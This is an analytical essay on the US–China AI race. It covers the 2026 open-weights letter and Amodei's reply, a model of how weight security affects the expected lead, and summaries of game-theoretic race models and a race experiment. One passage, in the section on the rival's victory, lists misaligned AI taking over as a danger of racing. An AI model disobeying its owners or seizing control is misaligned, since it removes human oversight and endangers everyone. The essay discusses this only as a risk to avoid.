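On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and many smaller companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can recall a model after its release, but argued that defenders against hacking need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is risky because someone could break into those too. They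 also asked lawmakers not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a coding company that signed, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that he welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models.

OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not. The Next Web quotes a critic who attributed this to Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", since the company sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

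Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, that the company had never asked for a ban. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but it wouldn't stop the Chinese army from using a Chinese model, and criminals would ignore it. He wanted three other things:

- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling
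- action against industrial-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle the question before release. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them.

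The two sides mean different things by a lead. The signatories say American leadership depends on how widely the country uses AI, not on "one frontier AI model". For them, a good free model from China is partly a benefit. Amodei worries about which country has the most powerful model, and that doesn't depend on whether China publishes its weights. Both positions suit the people who hold them. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, sell chips and computing power to anyone who wants to run a free model.

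Publishing models would damage the American lead only if an American company released its best model. China would then have it the same day, without having to steal it. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but keep their best models closed. An American company that publishes a model a year behind the frontier gives Chinese developers little, because they already have better ones.

### What security adds to the expected lead

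Theft of weights is only one way to lose a lead, and security slows the leader down. A small model shows when the trade is worth making. Call the current lead L, the period in question T, the drag from security s, and the lead that remains after a theft r. The chance of a theft during the period is p without the extra security and q with it. The expected lead at the end is

- without the extra security: (1 − p) × L + p × r
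- with it: (1 − q) × (L − sT) + q × r

Take a lead of 7 months, a period of 12 months, a drag of 5%, and one month of lead left after a theft. Suppose security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. Without it, the expected lead is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1, or 5.2 months. With it, the country loses 0.6 months to drag, and the expected lead is 0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × 1, or 5.86 months. Security pays for itself until the drag reaches

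(p − q)(L − r) / ((1 − q)T)

which is about 11% here. The inputs are illustrative. Seven months is close to the measured lead, but nobody knows the chance of theft, and the drag from strong security is nearly as uncertain.

| What changes | Expected lead without security | Expected lead with it | Security pays until drag reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 months | 5.86 months | 11% |
| Security cuts the risk only to 28% | 5.2 months | 4.89 months | 1.4% |
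| The lead is only 4 months | 3.1 months | 3.16 months | 5.6% |
| The thief can't build on what he steals | 6.6 months | 6.3 months | Just under 3% |
| Security cuts the risk from 90% to 30% | 1.6 months | 4.78 months | 43% |

As the second row illustrates, a company that adds checks and paperwork but leaves open a spy's easiest way in will slow its researchers and protect very little.

Stolen weights also become outdated, which the main example ignores. Suppose a thief takes a model one month behind the American frontier and can run it but learns nothing from it. China's own developers would have reached that level six months later anyway, and the United States would then be seven months ahead again. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the year, the average lead left at the end of the year is about 5.5 months instead of one, and security with a 5% drag makes the country slightly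 worse off (fourth row).

But a thief with the weights can probably do better than that, because he can distil the model as much as he likes, unmonitored and with its hidden reasoning visible. The Cipher Brief expects Chinese developers to transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, and to use models built for AI research to speed up their own. The right figure is therefore somewhere between the first row and the fourth, and closer to the first for a model that can do research. The lead at the end of the year may also be the wrong measure if the stolen model does its damage in the first month.

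A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen AI system. If American companies have 16 times as much, they could run 16 copies for each one the thief could run. Having fewer copies would be a serious handicap if he wanted to serve millions of customers or set thousands of copies to work on research. It would hardly matter to an intelligence service that wanted a few dozen copies to break into power stations. The model above measures only how good the best AI system is, so it exaggerates the loss from theft when the thief needs many copies, but not when he needs only a few.

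Security can't stop ideas from spreading, but the measured lead of seven months is already what remains after gossip, distillation and job changes. Those losses continue whether or not the weights are guarded, so they don't cancel the benefit of guarding them. They do reduce it, because a shorter lead leaves less for a thief to take. If copying cut the lead to four months, security would justify a slowdown only about half as large. Better defences against distillation would lengthen the lead and justify spending more time on protecting the weights.

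In the last row, theft is close to routine, as Harris says it is, and the extra security would be worth having even if it slowed development by 40%. Anyone who believes him should accept a lot of delay for security that works, and much less delay is justified if theft is rare.

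## When a lead is worth added risk

A month of lead has no value in itself, so the expected-lead example can't show how much danger a country should accept to keep it. The value premise compares winning, losing to a rival, and a disaster that ruins both sides. Researchers have put all three outcomes on one scale in models of AI races, mostly to find out why competitors might take risks that none of them wants.

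### A race between two teams

Much of this work follows a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

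Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of losing to a rival that causes no disaster depends on enmity, e, which is how bad the team thinks the rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, the team thinks the rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster, so losing is worth 0.5.

Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and each knows the other's.

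| | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 1 | A | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B cuts its safety | 1 | 0.79 | B | 21% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| A responds | 0.98 | 0.79 | A | 2% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Neither gains by changing again | 0.4 | Just over 0.2 | A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

B's first cut to its safety puts it just ahead, and a 79% chance of a safe victory is worth more to it than certain defeat. A gives up a little of its own safety to regain the lead, B cuts again, and they continue until A's safety is down to 0.4. B would then have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing. Each cut made sense for the team that made it. But A wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, and both teams end up with less than half of what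 they could have had.

In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives full safety. More teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.4, and enmity is still 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 73% with two teams and 87% with five.

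These figures are so high partly because full safety lowers a team's score by one point, which is more than either team's total capability. The model therefore builds in an extreme version of the drag premise. If the teams' capabilities were 7 and 5, with the same penalty for safety, team A could adopt full safety and still outscore team B, even if B adopted none.

### The safety tax

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) vary the safety tax, which is the extra cost of deploying an AI system that shares people's values instead of an equally capable one that does not. Players in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which improves their chance of winning. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Each 1% of extra performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about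 θ%.

Suppose a developer has odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster and doubles its spending on both performance and safety. Each is proportional to the square root of the spending on it. If θ is 0, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1. If θ is 1, they don't change, and if θ is 2, they fall to about 2.8 to 1 despite the doubled spending on safety.

Jensen and colleagues then gave one of two unequal players a discount on computing power. When the tax was high, helping the weaker player was worse for safety than helping the stronger one, because it brought the two closer together and they cut corners to stay competitive. When the tax was low, both kept their safety high even when close, and helping the weaker player could be the better choice. This last result depends on losers being able to cause disasters too. If only the winner can, helping the stronger player is better unless progress makes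 safety much easier.

A lead over China is therefore most useful for safety when safety measures would set American companies back the most. Scott Alexander estimated that the tests and audits in current and expected laws would add 1 to 2% to training costs. If he is right, a close Chinese rival gives American companies little reason to skip them. A close rival would be a stronger reason to avoid a long pause, which would set them back much more. But a lead doesn't provide this safety benefit if the country uses it as a reason never to pause.

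Jensen and colleagues solved their model by computer and checked their claims on many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. They found that when the tax was high, a discount for the stronger player could be worse than no discount.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing laboratories advance than they would under a common rule. Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the future profits of all three.

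When they race, the laboratories put half their computing power into this research and finish in 18 months. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their combined expected profits, they would put in 0.06% of it and take 69 months.

| What the laboratories do | Computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 5% | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | 5% | 57% |
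| All three race | 25% | 53.6% |
| All follow a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 5% | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 5% | 6% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 25% | 4.1% |

Raising safety's share of computing power to 25% helps less than it might because the racing laboratories respond by going faster. They move all their remaining computing power into research, which raises research's share from 50% to 75% and leaves none for customers. Since the White House Accord sets no limit on speed, Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race.

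The gap between racing and the common rule comes from how much danger a laboratory must avoid before it will accept another month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. A chance of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly cost of receiving profits later. A racing laboratory waits only if the month lowers H by at least

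N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is that monthly cost, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083, which is 33 times as high as under the common rule. The first part of the formula multiplies the cost of waiting by three because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second part, which is ten times larger, comes from the chance to take the prize from the other two.

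Gan's inputs are assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that share. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months is a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which is still a large reduction, but one of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

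In this model, waiting an extra 51 months also reduces the value of the laboratories' profits by only about 12%, at a discount rate of 0.25% a month. Someone hoping for a medicine that advanced AI might discover could consider a four-year delay much worse than that, but Gan leaves out such benefits. He also leaves out the losses that a catastrophe would impose on everyone outside the industry, which would be a reason to go even more slowly.

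A national debate also differs from this model because an American law would bind only American developers. In the table's closest case, a single laboratory slows. The other two then slow a little, from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit of a common rule. This supports the claim that restraint by one side achieves much less than restraint by both, but not the stronger claim that one-sided restraint achieves nothing.

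### Slowing down without a rule

Companies might also slow down because they fear a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any moment change how fast they advance AI. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

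The outcome depends on the average hazard of disaster during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting truce will hold.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or move together at the speed of safety knowledge.
- Above (1 − g)α, moving together is stable, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes a truce possible at lower levels of danger.

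In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A leader may let the follower catch up if it expects both to go slowly afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader expects its rival to keep racing whatever it does. Slowing down then earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing, because it gives up its head start for a short period of safety.

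When the danger is low, each firm does best by racing, which supports the value premise. But the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and they would race in fewer cases if they also cared about the public's losses. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

Hidden progress makes a truce harder to keep. If a firm can hide its newest work for six months while safety knowledge advances at half its top speed, it can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed development. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the time that work stays hidden by reporting on models before release.

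### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race online. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other player. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

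The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and a separate measure of players' taste for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title came from a later analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen safely, each additional step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about 34%.

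That effect barely reached statistical significance in the fullest analysis and lost it when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In two simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often, but neither result met the usual standard of significance. The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. After a rival made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same rose by more than 80% in the fullest analysis, although a different method gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance.

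The game also made carelessness more attractive than the other models do. Before any setback, two unsafe players each earned 2 points per round, while two safe players each earned 1. A setback harmed only the player who had it. The experiment fits the idea that competitors copy each other's risks, but it provides little evidence about how two companies would behave if one's mistake could ruin both.

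### If the rival's victory would be worse

Many supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this view in *Against racing to AGI*, then argue against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. People who hold this view expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. They fear that an authoritarian state would use that power to make its rule permanent.

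Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's measure of enmity makes it possible to say how bad a rival's victory would have to be. If d is the chance of disaster and w the chance of winning, the expected value is

(1 − d) × (1 − e × (1 − w))

Suppose that a careful United States has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster whichever country wins, and that racing raises these to 90% and 20%. Racing is then better if the rival's victory would be more than about 53% as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, this condition is hard to meet, but somebody who expects the rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny might think it is met.

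The case for racing is stronger if the rival would be more reckless. Suppose a rival victory carries a 30% chance of disaster, compared with 10% for a careful American victory and 20% for a rushed one. Racing is then better if a rival victory without a disaster would be more than about 36% as bad as a disaster. This is probably the most persuasive version of the reply, because it doesn't require believing that tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction.

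Neither version justifies skipping a measure that takes little time. If skipping a test raises the chance of winning from 70% to 70.5% and the chance of disaster from 10% to 11%, the country should do the test even if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If both sides reason this way, their fear of each other makes the disaster they both want to avoid more likely. In the two-team race, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the winner's safety from 0.4 to about 0.22, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 78%.

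In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the race model and found that it makes the race safer, because the loser has less to fear. Suppose the winner in the two-team race gives away half its prize, and both teams value donated money 60% as much as money they keep. The winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Expected value rises from 0.4 to 0.51 for A and from 0.2 to 0.35 for B, so both should want to sign. But they would also have to trust each other to keep the promise, and a winner with transformative AI might be able to ignore the courts. The United States and China would have even less reason to trust each other than two American companies do.

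Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing increases several dangers at once. Misaligned AI could take over, or whoever controls a well-behaved AI could use it to seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war to prevent it. Rapid disruption could break down social institutions, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Only a takeover by misaligned AI requires AI to disobey its owner, so a country could win the race, control its AI perfectly and still suffer a catastrophe.

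They describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 each, or 1 each after counting the extra risks |

Lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 doesn't change the best choice, because racing against a rival that races is still better than holding back, which is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They also note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worth −1, a country whose rival was certain to race would do better to hold back.

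Their case therefore depends mainly on whether a country can influence its rival. They think it can, through agreements and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, and they doubt that any country is certain to race. The evidence on Chinese intentions is too thin to settle this. But if the United States races because it assumes that China will, it may cause China to race.

They also question whether winning by a few months would bring domination. A country might need AI several generations ahead of its rival's, plus the factories to turn that advantage into weapons. If so, a seven-month lead over China could be very useful for business and intelligence without deciding who rules. That would greatly weaken the argument that the added risk is acceptable when compared with tyranny.

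### Spending a lead on safety

The other reply is that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Dario Amodei's idea that democracies could give up some of their lead is one example. The two-team race supports this reply, since the winner's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Jensen and colleagues found that the chance of disaster approaches zero if one player gets computing power cheaply enough, because the other player stops being a threat. But a smaller discount could raise the chance of disaster, so a modest increase in a lead may not improve safety.

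In the two-team race, one team starts with a lead, but a country that has to build its lead by skipping precautions takes on added risk. If it skips three months of safety work now and does three months of it later, it gains only if the later months are worth more than the ones it skipped.

People who think a lead is worth added risk argue that researchers can learn more about dangerous AI by studying more advanced models, and that those models may do some of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models. They add that laws and international agreements take time to negotiate, however capable the models are.

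In Gan's model, it is better to start safety research early. A month of research lowers all the danger still ahead by about 8%, so an early month protects against more than a late one. A laboratory that waits until the end also has to do its safety work while running a very dangerous model. But Gan assumes that safety researchers learn equally fast throughout. If they learned five times as fast with the final models, saving some of the lead for the end could make sense.

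A national lead also has no single owner who can decide to give up part of it for safety. As in the example of companies A and B, the leading American company can't pause for long without losing its place to an American rival, even though the country would still be ahead. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to slow all the leading companies, or the companies would have to agree to slow down together. People who value the lead because it allows time for safety work therefore have a reason to support the kind of common rule that many supporters of speed oppose.

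The companies would also have to be able to stop when the time came. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many safety tests are useful only to a developer that can act on a bad result. A company that has spent years treating every delay as a defeat may find it hard to stop.

A large lead can also be dangerous. If a country believes that its rival is about to gain permanent control, it may sabotage the rival's data centres or attack them with missiles. A leading country that paused just before that point to work on safety would have to protect its data centres as well as its files.

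### What theft would change

Safety work protects everyone, including a developer's competitors. In Gan's model, each laboratory therefore counts only a third of the danger it creates. With security, a developer that stops a thief keeps its own head start, so competition gives it a selfish reason to guard its weights that it doesn't have for preventing a shared disaster. Developers may still spend too little on security, since they ignore the harm a theft would do to the country.

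The experiment resembles a choice about security in that a setback harmed only the careless player. Many participants took the risk anyway, which suggests that self-interest may not be enough to make people careful when speed brings an immediate reward.

None of these formal models includes theft, and neither does the experiment. Bova and colleagues give each team a fixed capability. The players in the other models advance only by their own work, except where Gan considers laboratories that publish everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss theft without a formal model. They argue that a rival able to steal weights and skilled enough to use them may always catch up, which makes a decisive lead unlikely. The measured gap between American and Chinese AI models suggests that rivals haven't regularly caught up this way, but a model expected to bring military dominance would attract much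 more determined thieves.

Suppose that in the two-team race, B steals enough to raise its capability from 0.5 to 0.65, and A finds out. The lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, both teams cut their safety further, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%, which leaves B worse off as well as A.

B does better if the theft stays secret. A keeps its safety at 0.4 because it believes it is still well ahead, and B overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.35. B's expected value rises from 0.2 to almost 0.35, while A's falls from 0.4 to about 0.17. Whether or not the theft stays secret, the chance of disaster is higher than without the theft. Protecting A's secrets therefore makes the race safer as well as preserving A's lead.

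Secrecy has a drawback too, if Fudenberg and Koh are right that hidden progress makes truces harder to keep. A company that seals off its research to stop spies makes it harder for competitors to tell whether it is keeping its promises. It could reduce this problem by letting trusted evaluators measure and report its models' capabilities, without publishing its methods or letting the weights leave its premises.

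Gan's result on publishing is the most relevant to Edouard Harris's claim that the United States has no lead to lose. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by going faster, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Routine theft would have part of the same effect. If an American company's work reached China immediately, going faster would give the company no lead over China and would bring the dangerous models sooner for both countries. But whoever stole the work would still have a reason to race, because they could add it to their own and keep the result secret.
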